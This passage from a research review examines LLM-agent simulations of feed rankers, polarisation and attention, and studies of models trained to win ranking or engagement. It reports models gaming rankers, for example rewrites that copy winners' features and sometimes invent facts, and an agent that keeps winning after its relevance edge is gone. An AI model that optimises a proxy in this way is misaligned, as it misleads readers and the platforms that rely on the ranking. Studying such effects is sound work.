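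Three problems appeared. First, agents mostly followed others from their own party. The E–I index, which is the share of connections that cross party lines minus the share that don't, averaged −0.84, so about 92% of connections stayed within a party. Second, attention was very unequal, with 10% of posts receiving 90% of the reposts. Third, more partisan agents attracted slightly more followers and reposts.

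Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise "in the absence of recommendation algorithms", but their basic platform has one. Each agent sees five posts from accounts it follows and five high-engagement posts from other accounts, chosen with a probability that depends on their reposts. Half of the feed therefore already favours popular posts, much as a simple engagement ranker would.

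The chronological version is a better test of their claim because it shows the five newest posts by strangers. The table compares it with the basic platform and three other ways of choosing those posts. All results are averages over five runs.

| How the platform chooses strangers' posts | Most followers | Average followers | Most reposts | Average reposts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By reposts (basic platform) | 203 | 6.9 | 243 | 1.1 |
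| Newest first | 56 | 6.9 | 57 | 1.1 |
| Fewer reposts favoured | 132 | 7.4 | 121 | 1.2 |
| Other party's posts favoured | 188 | 6.9 | 181 | 1.1 |
| Empathy and reasoning favoured | 168 | 5.9 | 180 | 1.1 |

Larooij and Törnberg describe the improvements as modest, but the chronological feed made attention much less concentrated. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and 1 when one account has everything, fell from 0.83 to 0.51 for followers and from 0.94 to 0.73 for reposts. On average, the agents reposted as much as before but spread their reposts over more posts, so popularity ranking had given the most successful posts much of their advantage.

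The other two problems remained. Agents still followed their own party, and the correlation between partisanship and attention became stronger. The agents' own choices about whom to follow and what to repost were enough to produce both patterns, which is the best evidence from these experiments that ranking is not the only source of harmful selection.

The simulation is weaker evidence about partisanship than about party divisions. On the basic platform, the correlation between partisanship and reposts was only 0.09, so partisanship accounted for less than 1% of the variation in reposts. Its correlation with followers was 0.11, and almost zero in one of the five runs.

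A stronger correlation doesn't necessarily mean stronger selection, because selection depends on the covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of the trait and the reward. If the correlation doubled but the standard deviation of reposts fell to a third, the covariance would fall by a third. The chronological feed distributed reposts much more evenly, so it may have weakened selection for partisanship even though the correlation rose. Each persona's partisanship was also fixed in the simulation, so no agent could become more partisan to gain reposts.

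The bridging feed, in the last row of the table, weakened the link between partisanship and attention more than any other version. It moved the E–I index to −0.74, which means about 87% of connections were within a party. However, the feed uses software to rate how much empathy and reasoning a post's text expresses, rather than counting approval across political divides, so an optimised agent could learn to sound empathetic without persuading anyone on the other side.

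A model based on real behaviour gives more favourable results for chronological feeds. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted their model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022, then simulated a chronological feed for everyone. In every month, users spread their retweets over more accounts and the audiences of different accounts overlapped more, though engagement fell modestly. Simulated campaigns to make users more careful about misinformation left the overlap essentially unchanged.

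Both results can be right. Larooij and Törnberg measured whom agents chose to follow, while Pisani and colleagues measured whose posts users retweeted. The Italian model also assumes that users never retweet an account they did not retweet the month before, so it leaves out how users discover new accounts. Its simulated levels of segregation correlated less closely with the real ones (0.61) than its simulated engagement did (0.86).

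### Changes in opinion and variety

Recommenders can also affect opinions simply by showing people more posts. In a simulated discussion of remote work among 100 agents, Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compared their recommender, which shows each post to four extra agents, with one that adds permanent connections between agents beforehand. They scored opinions from −1 to 1 and measured polarisation as the variance of those scores.

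Polarisation ended at 0.64 without recommendations. Both methods raised it, by between 0.05 and 0.12 depending on how they chose the agents. But agents with recommendations also read more posts. When Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues stopped each simulation at the same total number of showings, the increases shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. So some of the recommender's apparent effect came from the larger number of showings. Comparing a model's posts with and without a ranker could lead to the same mistake if the ranker also increases total showings.

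Sarangi and colleagues found a larger effect when they rebuilt an earlier simulation of echo chambers and varied only whose opinions each agent saw. Polarisation, on a different scale, ended at 2.72 when agents saw similar opinions, 2.43 when the choice was random and 1.80 when they saw opposing ones. Yet the correlation between agents' opinions and their neighbours' was no lower with opposing opinions (0.41) than with similar ones (0.38). The choice of language model affected this correlation far more than the choice of feed. In a later version with a Twitter-like feed, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Qwen3.5-4B changed the correlation from 0.41 to −0.11.

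Other experiments measure how varied a feed stays as the recommender learns. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two kinds of recommender for Amazon products. Traditional recommenders score each product separately. Generative recommenders represent each product as a short sequence of codes and generate the codes of the next recommendation, much as a language model generates words. In each of 15 rounds, every agent chose one product from a list of five, and the recommender retrained on everyone's choices. There were about 5,000 agents for office products and 20,000 for toys.

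The researchers measured the overlap between different users' lists by dividing the number of products two lists share by the number that appear in either. Two lists of five with one product in common score 1/9, or 0.11.

| Recommender | Type | Final overlap, office products | Final overlap, toys |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Traditional | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Traditional | 0.138 | 0.037 |
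| TIGER | Generative | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| OneRec | Generative | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang, Sun and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders generally keep users' lists more distinct. That holds for office products, but for toys, OneRec ended with the most overlap. Codes based on which products the same people buy narrowed the recommendations more than codes based on product descriptions. If posts behave the same way, a niche strategy would last longer under a ranker that relies on what a post is about. The simulation can't test this because its products never change and it has no creators.

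Sukiennik, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SimTok*, also measured the variety of content viewers saw. In a simulation with 20 agents, they report smaller filter bubbles after changing how strongly a short-video recommender learns from different reactions and how it handles cold starts.

### Moving news up the feed

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring which posts gain. They gave 13,835 agents feeds of 40 real tweets and tested several ways to increase engagement with reliable news. They built the study on OASIS but drew the tweets at random instead of matching them to each agent.

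| Change to the feed | News engagements per agent per step | News as a share of all engagement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.027 | 1.1% |
| Two news posts added | 0.227 | 7.6% |
| Four news posts added | 0.363 | 12.0% |
| Two added, shown as posts by celebrities | 0.347 | 15.0% |
| Two added, in first and third place | 1.618 | 40.8% |

Adding two news posts in first and third place produced seven times as much engagement as adding the same two in random places. Changing the author's name and adding a verified label raised engagement by about half, mostly through reposts and follows. Neither change altered the text, so in this simulation a post's position and apparent author could outweigh its wording.

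The simulated effect of position is probably too large. With the unmodified feed, 70% of engagement went to the first three posts, whether or not they were news. People also favour the top of a feed, but they scroll through it, while each agent receives all 40 posts in one prompt. Language models tend to use some parts of a long prompt more than others. Li, Wertz and colleagues therefore recommend separating a post's rank from its place in the prompt. Without this separation, an engagement test with a ranker would exaggerate the benefit of a small improvement in rank.

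They checked the simulation against human behaviour only for the added news posts, using a 2024 field experiment in which Yu and colleagues nudged YouTube's recommendations towards news. News rose by 12 percentage points as a share of what people were shown and by 16 points as a share of what they watched, so the ratio of extra viewing to extra exposure was 1.36. In the simulation, the ratio of extra engagement to extra exposure was 1.33 with two added posts and 1.11 with four.

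The agreement is encouraging, but the test was not demanding. Agents that picked posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news would make up the same share of their engagement as of their feed. The check is therefore weak evidence that agents prefer the posts that people prefer, and no comparable human experiment exists for the celebrity names or the change in position.

### Which writing gains from a change of ranker

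*LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) reports one of the few experiments that compare ways of writing under more than one recommender. As in Pagan and colleagues' audit, language models rank posts under different prompts. Under a neutral prompt, the share of posts about news and social concerns was 27.6 percentage points higher among chosen posts than among rejected ones. The chosen posts were also longer, by an average of 14 to 40 characters depending on the goal, and generally more negative and opinionated. Posts that mentioned other accounts did worse.

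The goal stated in the prompt changed which features mattered. A post's topic explained 11.4% of the variation in selection when the prompt asked for controversial posts, but only 1.0% when it asked for popular ones. Including a link explained 2.6% when the prompt asked for informative posts and at most 0.9% otherwise. A writer could therefore gain exposure by adding links when the prompt favours informative posts, or by changing the topic when it favours controversial ones. These results cover only exposure, since no audience responded to the chosen posts.

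Other experiments vary the writing but keep the recommender fixed. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues added a dismissive sentence to a post in favour of remote work and showed both versions to agents who disagreed. With the added sentence, the share of agents who moved towards the writer's view fell from 53% to 27%. A ranker that counts replies might still favour the ruder version, but the experiment did not include replies.

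In OASIS, Yang and colleagues had the same accounts post four true news stories and an invented version of each to about a million agents. In all four cases, the invented story led to more posts on related subjects than the true one. The experiment used only one recommender, so it can't show whether this happened because agents reacted more to the invented stories or because the recommender showed them to more agents.

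Posting frequency is also a strategy, and the model of Italian Twitter uses real data to estimate how visibility varies with it. Accounts that posted more were more visible, but twice as many posts brought less than twice the exposure. However, Pisani and colleagues take the accounts' posts as given and do not model how writers would respond to a chronological feed.

In *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026), some creators follow a fixed three-day plan, while others use a GPT-4 planner that sees current trends and the creator's recent results. The experiment varies the planner, the share of creators who use it and the ways they can earn money, but not the recommender. Peng and colleagues likewise leave changes to the recommendation rules for future work.

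None of the experiments that switched recommenders let writers change their posts in response. *CHASE* (2026) has creators repeatedly adapt to a ranker that stays the same.

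## Agents that learn from a ranker's decisions

In an engagement test, a model learns from what an audience prefers. A few experiments use rank or exposure to guide the writing instead. *CHASE* does this without readers. One language model ranks documents, another rewrites some of the low-ranked ones to resemble the top-ranked ones, and the cycle repeats for 20 rounds.

### The four steps of *CHASE*

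The documents in *CHASE* cover six domains. For retail products, video games and books, the ranker acts as a recommendation engine. For web pages, news and debates, it searches for documents that answer a question. Each domain has 20 queries, and five to ten documents compete for each query. A round has four steps.

1. Rank. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a Google model, ranks the documents for each query five times. The researchers shuffle the documents before each ranking and average the results, because a model's ranking can depend on the order in which it reads them.

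2. Find what the winners share. The top 10% of documents count as winners. Software measures 25 features of every document, such as its length, headings, citations and similarity to the query, and a logistic regression estimates which features best separate winners from losers. The five strongest features, set to the winners' average values, form the target profile.

3. Rewrite. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini edits a random 29% or so of the losing documents towards that profile, with instructions to keep all the facts and invent nothing.

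4. Evaluate. At the start and every fifth round, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scores each document's accuracy, completeness and usefulness from 1 to 5.

The main result is the rank correlation between a document's closeness to the winning profile and its judged quality. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Domain | Correlation at start | Correlation at round 20 | Quality at start | Quality at round 20 |
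|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 0.110 | 0.063 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Video games | 0.129 | 0.062 | 2.27 | 2.23 |
| Books | 0.022 | 0.004 | 3.02 | 2.84 |
| Web | 0.202 | 0.095 | 2.91 | 2.83 |
| News | 0.164 | 0.060 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| Debate | 0.104 | 0.039 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

Resembling a winner became a worse sign of quality in every domain, with the correlation between the two falling by 0.068 on average. The documents' quality changed much less. It rose in retail and fell slightly in the other five domains, where only books lost more than a tenth of a point.

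It was always a weak indicator, though, since even the highest starting correlation was only 0.202. Most of the decline came in the first five rounds, when the average across domains fell from 0.122 to 0.068. The average ended at 0.054. The correlation for news was higher at round 15 (0.191) than at the start, so if the experiment had stopped then, the results would have shown a decline in five domains instead of six.

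Imitation may explain part of the decline. For example, once weak documents copy the headings of good ones, a ranker can no longer use headings to tell good documents from weak ones, even if no document has become worse.

### Checks on the *CHASE* result

To test whether rewriting alone could cause the decline, the researchers repeated the experiment in three domains with randomly chosen targets instead of the winners' profile.

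| Domain | Change in correlation, winners' profile | Change in correlation, random targets |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.047 | +0.001 |
| Debate | −0.065 | +0.014 |
| News | −0.104 | −0.036 |

Correlations fell more under the winners' profile than in the control, which suggests that copying winners does more damage than rewriting in general. But the control used only three runs per domain. In debate, the control's correlation started at 0.009, compared with 0.104 in the main experiment, so there was almost no positive correlation to lose.

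The researchers also checked whether rank is a reasonable proxy for exposure. They had the ranking model answer each query and cite its sources, then compared the ranks of cited and uncited documents. A cited document outranked an uncited one about 85% of the time, from 73% in retail to 93% in news. Rank therefore predicts which sources appear in an AI-written answer, at least when the same model ranks the documents and writes the answer.

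The features that distinguished winners varied by domain. In retail, bold text and readability were among the strongest by round 20. In some domains, certain kinds of evidence correlated with lower rank, but this doesn't show that they caused it. The documents hardly became more alike, although CHASE stands for "Content Homogenization under rAnking Signal Exploitation". The average cosine similarity of their embeddings changed by at most 0.014 in any domain.

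In the closest thing to a measure of harm, another Claude model audited 3,472 rewrites and found invented facts in 3.4%, missing citations in 2.3% and missing quotations in 2.1%. Some inventions may come from conflicting instructions. If the winners had more quotations, the prompt told the rewriter to add quotations from experts but not to invent any.

The 3.4% is a rate per rewrite, and a document that never wins goes through about 5.7 rewrites in 20 rounds. If each rewrite carried the same independent risk, about 18% of these documents would gain at least one invented fact. The researchers did not report a separate audit for the random targets, so it is unclear whether pressure from the ranker made invented facts more common.

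### Search results and social feeds

*CHASE* ranks documents for a query, as do the search experiments below. The query specifies what the reader wants, and the competing documents all cover roughly the same subject. In a feed, a post about chess can compete with a post about a bombing for the attention of someone who asked for neither. These experiments also have no followers, reports or personal matching. They can show how wording adapts to a ranker, but not which subjects or audiences a creator should choose, or how often to post.

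### Turning rankings into training data

*CHASE* changes documents but leaves the models as they are. *RLRF* (Mordo, Dekel and colleagues, 2025), short for "reinforcement learning from ranker feedback", trains the model that writes the documents. In its competitions, several agents (usually five) start with the same short document and edit it over 30 rounds to rank higher for a query. The agents see the order of the documents but not the scores behind it.

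For training, copies of one model compete on 450 queries. The researchers take one early round per query and record the prompt, the top-ranked document and the bottom-ranked one. They then use a version of direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs. In its standard form, it minimises

L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) ) ]

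Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the top document and y⁻ is the bottom one. π is the probability under the model in training, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds to each pair. The loss falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the top document rises relative to the same ratio for the bottom one.

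Unlike El and Zou's rejection fine-tuning, this method also learns from the loser, but it too ignores the margin of victory.

Mordo and colleagues also tried a simpler version without competitors, in which the model writes five variants of one document and the ranker picks the best and worst. The table gives the share of rounds in which each trained agent came first against untrained agents built on other models. With five agents, chance would give 20%.

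| Model | Source of training pairs | Trained agent | Best untrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Variants of one document | 29% | 20% |
| Mistral | Competition | 60% | 11% |
| Gemma | Competition | 34% | 19% |
| Qwen | Competition | 33% | 18% |
| Llama | Competition | 24% | 24% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four models before training. Mordo and colleagues conclude from its results that an agent has to learn how rivals behave as well as which documents rank highly. That is plausible, but the competitions also produced more varied documents, so clearer contrasts in the training pairs may explain the results.

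The trained Mistral agent did not always win by writing more relevant documents. Each document was scored by how many of three crowd workers judged it relevant to its query. In the first round, the trained agent averaged 2.73 and an untrained rival 1.83. By round 30 the scores were almost equal, at 2.80 and 2.77, yet the trained agent still came first in 66% of games and the untrained one in 6%. The ranker was rewarding something that the relevance ratings did not capture, perhaps a difference too small to show on a four-value scale.

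### Faithfulness and transfer to other rankers

Training against the ranker did not make the text less faithful to its source. In a separate one-round test, Mordo and colleagues measured roughly what share of the sentences in an edited document had support in the original. The trained Mistral agent scored 0.41 and the untrained one 0.35. The trained agent was also more faithful in most rounds of the repeated competitions.

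Both agents were far less faithful than the students in an earlier competition, who scored 0.79. An untrained Gemma model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.94, so the choice of model mattered much more than training against the ranker. The measure also counts a true sentence as unfaithful if the original doesn't support it, so a low score is weak evidence that a text is false.

This result differs from El and Zou's finding that Qwen invented more numbers after training on audience votes. One possible reason is that E5, the main ranker in *RLRF*, compares a document's embedding with the query's. An invented statistic helps only if it brings the two embeddings closer together, whereas an audience persona may find it impressive.

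Mordo and colleagues also tested whether the training carries over to other rankers. They used the embedding rankers E5 and Contriever, a second version of E5 trained on labelled examples, and BM25, an older method based on the words a document shares with the query.

| Ranker in training | Ranker in the test | Trained agent | Best untrained rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | E5 | 60% | 11% |
| E5 | E5, labelled version | 27% | 20% |
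| E5 | Contriever | 28% | 25% |
| E5 | BM25 | 29% | 21% |
| Contriever | E5 | 50% | 15% |
| Contriever | E5, labelled version | 44% | 17% |
| Contriever | BM25 | 58% | 12% |

Mordo and colleagues describe this as effective transfer. That description fits the agent trained on Contriever better than the one trained on E5, which lost about four-fifths of its 40-point lead over chance when the ranker changed. A platform that updates its ranker may therefore remove most of one agent's advantage and barely affect another's. All the tests used the same Mistral model, so it is unclear whether training on Contriever generally produces more transferable strategies.

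### Rewards for spreading through a network

Even without a ranker, a post's exposure can depend on who shares it. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to write posts that spread through a simulated network. In most runs, the model completed the phrase "Cats are the most…" and posted the result from one account.

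Every user has an opinion x between 0 and 1, where 1 is most favourable. A classifier gives the post a sentiment score s on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages if

|s − x| ≤ 0.2

and the post then reaches that user's followers. When it stops spreading, the model receives the reward

R = √(f × A)

where A is the number of users who engaged and f is a readability score, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level. That score rises with longer words and sentences, so the reward favours complicated prose. Moving from a grade level of 8 to 12 is worth as much as a 50% increase in engagement.

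This reward can differ sharply from an audience vote. Suppose an author has ten followers, each with an opinion of 0.8, and another 1,000 people, all at 0.5, follow those ten. A post with a sentiment of 0.5 matches the larger group's opinion exactly, but the author's own followers ignore it, so it never reaches that group. A post at 0.65 is close enough to both groups to reach all 1,010 people. If everyone saw both posts, the first would get 1,000 likes and the second 1,010, so they would score almost the same on an engagement test.

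The model learned to match its sentiment to the network's opinions, staying positive where they were positive and turning negative where they were negative. Learning to write negatively usually took longer because the untrained model tended to write positively. The model also found a sentiment that spread well when opinions covered the whole range. Training generally went faster when the model posted from a central account. The model sometimes failed to reach the best result within the 80 training steps, for example when it posted from the smallest community in a loosely clustered network with evenly spread opinions.

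Larger untrained models, including GPT-4o, did about as well in positive networks but much worse in the others. They had no information about the network, so the gap mostly shows the value of feedback.

Coppolillo and colleagues also used real follower networks from debates on X about Brexit and a 2016 Italian referendum. In early runs on the Brexit network, the model drifted towards the more prominent Leave side, so they trained it separately on each side's largest community. They then simulated the spread of sample posts from the model and of real tweets. The generated Leave post reached 2,799 users and the real one 2,700. The generated Remain post reached 2,422, about a third fewer than the real one's 3,739, although Coppolillo and colleagues describe the results as highly comparable.

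In this simulation, a post's content affects its spread only through sentiment. A true claim and a false one with the same sentiment and readability earn the same reward, so the training selects neither for nor against accuracy. One sample post states that Italy's constitution contradicts the referendum, although the constitution provides for such votes. The simulation can't show whether falsehoods like this spread better than the truth.

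### Creators who plan around trends

*LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* simulates a recommender that gives creators' new videos about 100 impressions. Videos that perform well move on to about 500 and then to a viral stage. GPT-4 gives each participating creator a three-day plan with themes, hashtags, captions and prompts to viewers, such as an invitation to follow. The researchers assigned this planner to 0%, 20%, 50% or 100% of creators, and the rest used a fixed template.

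| Measure | Fixed template | GPT-4 planner |
|---|---|---|
| Average watch time | 9.680 seconds | 9.668 seconds |
| Inequality of views (Gini) | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| Gift revenue | 5,491 | 5,690 |
| Inequality of gift revenue (Gini) | 0.624 | 0.584 |

Gift revenue rose by 199 of the simulation's virtual coins, or 3.6%. This increase is smaller than the standard deviation in either group (353 and 484), so it could be chance. The planner's averages also appear to include the runs in which no creator used it, which would dilute any effect. Revenue became more equal as more creators adopted the planner, and early adopters had no stable advantage.

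The researchers infer from the unchanged watch time that the platform's recommendations and promotion affect exposure more than creators' plans do. A second experiment partly supports this inference. When the platform itself used GPT-4 to predict popular hashtags and boost them, the Gini coefficient for views rose from 0.886 to 0.964, a much larger change than the planner produced.

However, better writing has little chance of improving results in the simulator. It converts a video's title and description into random numbers that depend on the exact text, so a slightly better caption produces an unrelated set of numbers. Simulated viewers can't respond to whether a caption is funny or misleading. The planner also receives recent results in its prompt, but it isn't trained to favour plans that succeeded.

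CreAgent (2025) comes closer to a platform with creators who adapt. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026) describes it as a simulation of YouTube in which language models play both users and creators, built to evaluate recommenders over long periods. According to Mordo and colleagues, its creators are trained with reinforcement learning, but the aim is to make the simulated videos resemble those on the real platform. If that works, CreAgent can show how typical creators respond to a recommender, though an agent trained purely for exposure might behave quite differently.

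### How the reward signals compare

Unlike Meta's ad-writing model AdLlama, none of these agents learned from real people's reactions. The table lists El and Zou's audience votes alongside the other signals.

| Experiment | What guides the writing | Strategy that emerged | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| El and Zou | Votes by 20 personas | More appealing posts, with more invented numbers from Qwen and fewer from Llama | Disinformation and unsafe encouragement |
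| *CHASE* | Features of top-ranked documents | Copying winners' formatting and other features | Judged quality and an audit of rewrites |
| Mordo and colleagues | Top and bottom of a ranking | Text closer to the query, with larger edits each round | Faithfulness to the original |
| Coppolillo and colleagues | Spread among followers | Matching the network's sentiment | None |
| Short-video digital twin | Trends and recent results, in a prompt | Plans built around current trends | None |

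The agents' strategies closely follow what each scoring process can detect. E5 measures similarity to a query, and the trained agent moved closer to the query. Coppolillo and colleagues' network responds to sentiment, and their model adjusted its sentiment. The last two experiments in the table could not have detected an increase in invented facts, even if a ranker had caused one.

No published study appears to have trained the same agent with and without a ranker and measured harm both ways. El and Zou trained with only an audience, and Mordo and colleagues with only a ranker. Their results aren't directly comparable because the models, tasks and measures of harm differ. The random-target control in *CHASE* is the closest to such a comparison, since it keeps the rewriter and removes the ranker's guidance. But it replaces that guidance with random targets rather than an audience's preferences,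 so it can't show whether a ranker makes engagement training more or less harmful.

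## Model-written text on live platforms

Meta and X have both put model-written text through selection systems that respond to real users. On Facebook, a model learned to write ads that people click, and Meta's delivery system determined how often each version appeared. On X, language models write fact-checking notes, and a bridging score determines which notes the public sees.

### How Meta trained AdLlama

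Facebook advertisers can type in an ad and have a language model suggest variations. They choose up to five versions to run, and Meta's delivery system favours the ones that perform best. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues describe how they used click data to train AdLlama, a seven-billion-parameter model, to suggest these variations.

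The data came from advertisers who had written several versions of an ad themselves. The versions in each pair had the same image, title and targeting criteria, and differed only in their main text. The version with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by impressions) counted as the better one. Jiang and colleagues collected about 7 million pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry score to them. Each comparison reflected thousands of showings to real people instead of the votes of 20 personas.

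On new pairs, this reward model picked the better version about 57% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But chance also affects which version gets more clicks. The researchers required at least 2,000 impressions per version. If two ads have true click rates of 3.3% and 3.1%, the better one will get more clicks only about 64% of the time after 2,000 impressions each, so even a perfect judge of ads would often disagree with data like these.

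Jiang and colleagues attribute the differences in click rate to the text, because everything else about the ads was the same. But two versions with the same targeting criteria can still reach different people. If the delivery system showed one version mainly to people who click often, its click rate would be higher because of its audience, and the reward model would learn to score its wording too highly.

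The researchers then used reinforcement learning to maximise

r(x, y) − β × D − α × length(y)

Here x is the original ad, y is the new text, r is the reward model's score, D measures how far the model has moved from its starting point, and α and β are weights. No term measures whether the ad is true. The length penalty was included because the model tended to write longer and longer ads. After enough training, the score kept rising while the text became irrelevant or repetitive, so the researchers chose an earlier version using a second reward model and a small number of human judgements.

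### The ten-week trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model that had only learned to imitate good ads. AdLlama raised the click-through rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The 95% confidence interval for the increase is roughly 0.7% to 13%, so AdLlama probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

Clicks per advertiser also rose. Impressions showed no detectable change, but they may have risen too. The best estimate was a small rise, with a standard error almost as large. At a click rate of 3.1%, that many extra impressions would account for about two-fifths of the extra clicks.

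Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, but not more ads. This could explain part of the higher click rate, because the delivery system had more versions to choose from. If the click rates of an ad's possible versions were spread evenly between 2.6% and 3.4%, and the system always found the best one, the best of three versions would average 3.20% and the best of four would average 3.24%. The gain is only about 1%, so better wording probably explains most of the increase unless versions differ much more than this.

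### What click rate per impression leaves out

Jiang and colleagues do not explain why impressions held steady, but budgets are a likely reason. An advertiser who spends $300 at $10 per 1,000 impressions gets 30,000 impressions regardless of the ad's text. Raising the click rate from 3.1% to 3.3% brings 990 clicks instead of 930. If the advertiser instead pays per click and the same budget covers 930 clicks, the ad with the higher click rate uses up the budget after about 28,200 impressions, so it is shown less often.

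Ad auctions can have the opposite effect. Many factor in predicted clicks, so an advertiser with a more clickable ad may win more slots or pay less for them. The trial can't separate these effects.

Advertisers largely buy their exposure, whereas an ordinary post's exposure depends on the ranker. If that exposure were proportional to the post's response rate, a 6.7% higher response rate would increase total engagement by about 14%. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much an ordinary post would gain from the same improvement in wording.

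Click rate also doesn't measure what people do after they click. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it is a stand-in for purchases, which are too rare to measure as reliably. Suppose a plain ad gets 310 clicks from 10,000 impressions, and 10% of the people who click buy the product. An exaggerated ad gets 330 clicks from the same number of impressions, but only 9% buy after learning more. The exaggerated ad has a 6% higher click rate but slightly fewer sales (about 30 instead of 31).

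The researchers did not measure deception, so the trial can't show whether AdLlama made more false claims than the model it replaced. Both models were trained partly on ads rewritten by a larger language model, and Jiang and colleagues note that such data contained more invented details. Advertisers had to approve each version, which probably stopped some false claims, but they have little reason to reject an exaggeration that they profit from.

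AdLlama is good evidence that training on real clicks can raise the response rate on a live platform, but it is not evidence that a selection system gives the resulting text more exposure.

### How the bridging algorithm scores a note

Community Notes works quite differently. Volunteers write short notes to correct or add context to posts on X, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original bridging algorithm, which predicts the rating that rater u will give note n as

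rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. The term μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is the rater's leniency. The factors f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note, so their product is positive when the viewpoints match and negative when they clash. The note intercept, i_n, is the approval that the other terms don't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

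The algorithm infers the factors from which raters have agreed with each other, without being given the party each rater supports. In practice, negative values correspond to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones. The 2022 version worked in four steps.

1. Keep only notes with at least five ratings and raters who have given at least ten.

2. Choose the values that make the squared prediction errors as small as possible, with a penalty on large values. The penalty weight is 0.15 for μ and the intercepts but only 0.03 for the factors.

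3. Provisionally label a note helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and not helpful if it is −0.08 or lower. All other notes need more ratings.

4. Remove raters whose early ratings matched fewer than 66% of these labels, along with raters whose own notes did badly. Then repeat the calculation and apply the same thresholds.

Only notes with a final label of helpful appear to the public.

Suppose 80 left-leaning raters, each with a factor of −1, and 20 right-leaning raters, each with a factor of +1, rate two notes. Let μ be 0.2 and every rater's leniency be zero. This example omits the penalties because they have little effect with this many ratings.

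| Note | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | Total approval | Note factor | Note intercept | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 95% | 10% | 78 of 100 | −0.425 | 0.325 | No |
| Balanced | 70% | 70% | 70 of 100 | 0 | 0.500 | Yes |

For the partisan note, the predicted rating is 0.2 + 0.325 + 0.425 = 0.95 from raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.325 − 0.425 = 0.10 from raters on the right. It gets more approval than the balanced note, so it would win a test that counted likes, but the algorithm attributes much of that approval to shared politics.

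The unequal penalties matter most when only one side rates a note. If the 20 right-leaning raters had not rated the partisan note, its 95% approval could reflect either quality or politics. A large intercept is penalised five times as heavily as an equally large factor, so the best fit attributes five-sixths of the unexplained 0.75 to politics and leaves an intercept of only 0.125. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% of ratings to be helpful, would have shown this note to everyone.

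Wojcik and colleagues tested the selected notes in survey experiments with Twitter users. In December 2021, notes chosen by this kind of algorithm made people 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the 84% rule. The team also used that survey to pick the algorithm, so the result may overstate the algorithm's effect. In the next survey, which also included notes below the final threshold, the reduction was 26%.

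X has since added further rules. According to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, one blocks a note if its early ratings are sharply polarised, even if most are positive. But the score still measures agreement between people with different views, not accuracy. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, also point out that the model gives careless and careful raters equal influence once it has accounted for ideology.

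### AI-written notes in the field

X began admitting AI note writers in September 2025. They submit notes through a public interface, and only people rate the notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran one such writer from November 2025 to January 2026. A Grok model searched for evidence, and GPT-5-mini decided whether each post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. The writer produced 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. The table gives the average share of helpful ratings per note.

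| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% |

All three groups rated the AI notes higher than the human notes, and a bridging score should reward such broad support. Yet X showed 13.07% of the AI notes to the public, compared with 18.02% of the human notes.

Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. At that point, an AI writer could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI notes. The AI notes therefore had less time to collect ratings, and received a median of 22, compared with 51 for human notes.

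Having few ratings lowers a note's score even if all of them are favourable, because the penalty on the intercept does not shrink when a note has less data. If n raters give a note an average unexplained approval of m, and the penalty is equivalent to c ratings of zero, the intercept is

i_n = m × n / (n + c)

Suppose m is 0.50 and c is 3 (an invented value). With 50 ratings, the note scores 0.47 and passes the 0.40 threshold. With ten equally good ratings, it scores 0.38 and fails. Whether a note is shown to the public therefore depends partly on how many raters see it.

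Li and Bakker checked this explanation by comparing notes with similar numbers of ratings or similar submission times.

| Notes compared | AI notes shown | Human notes shown |
|---|---|---|
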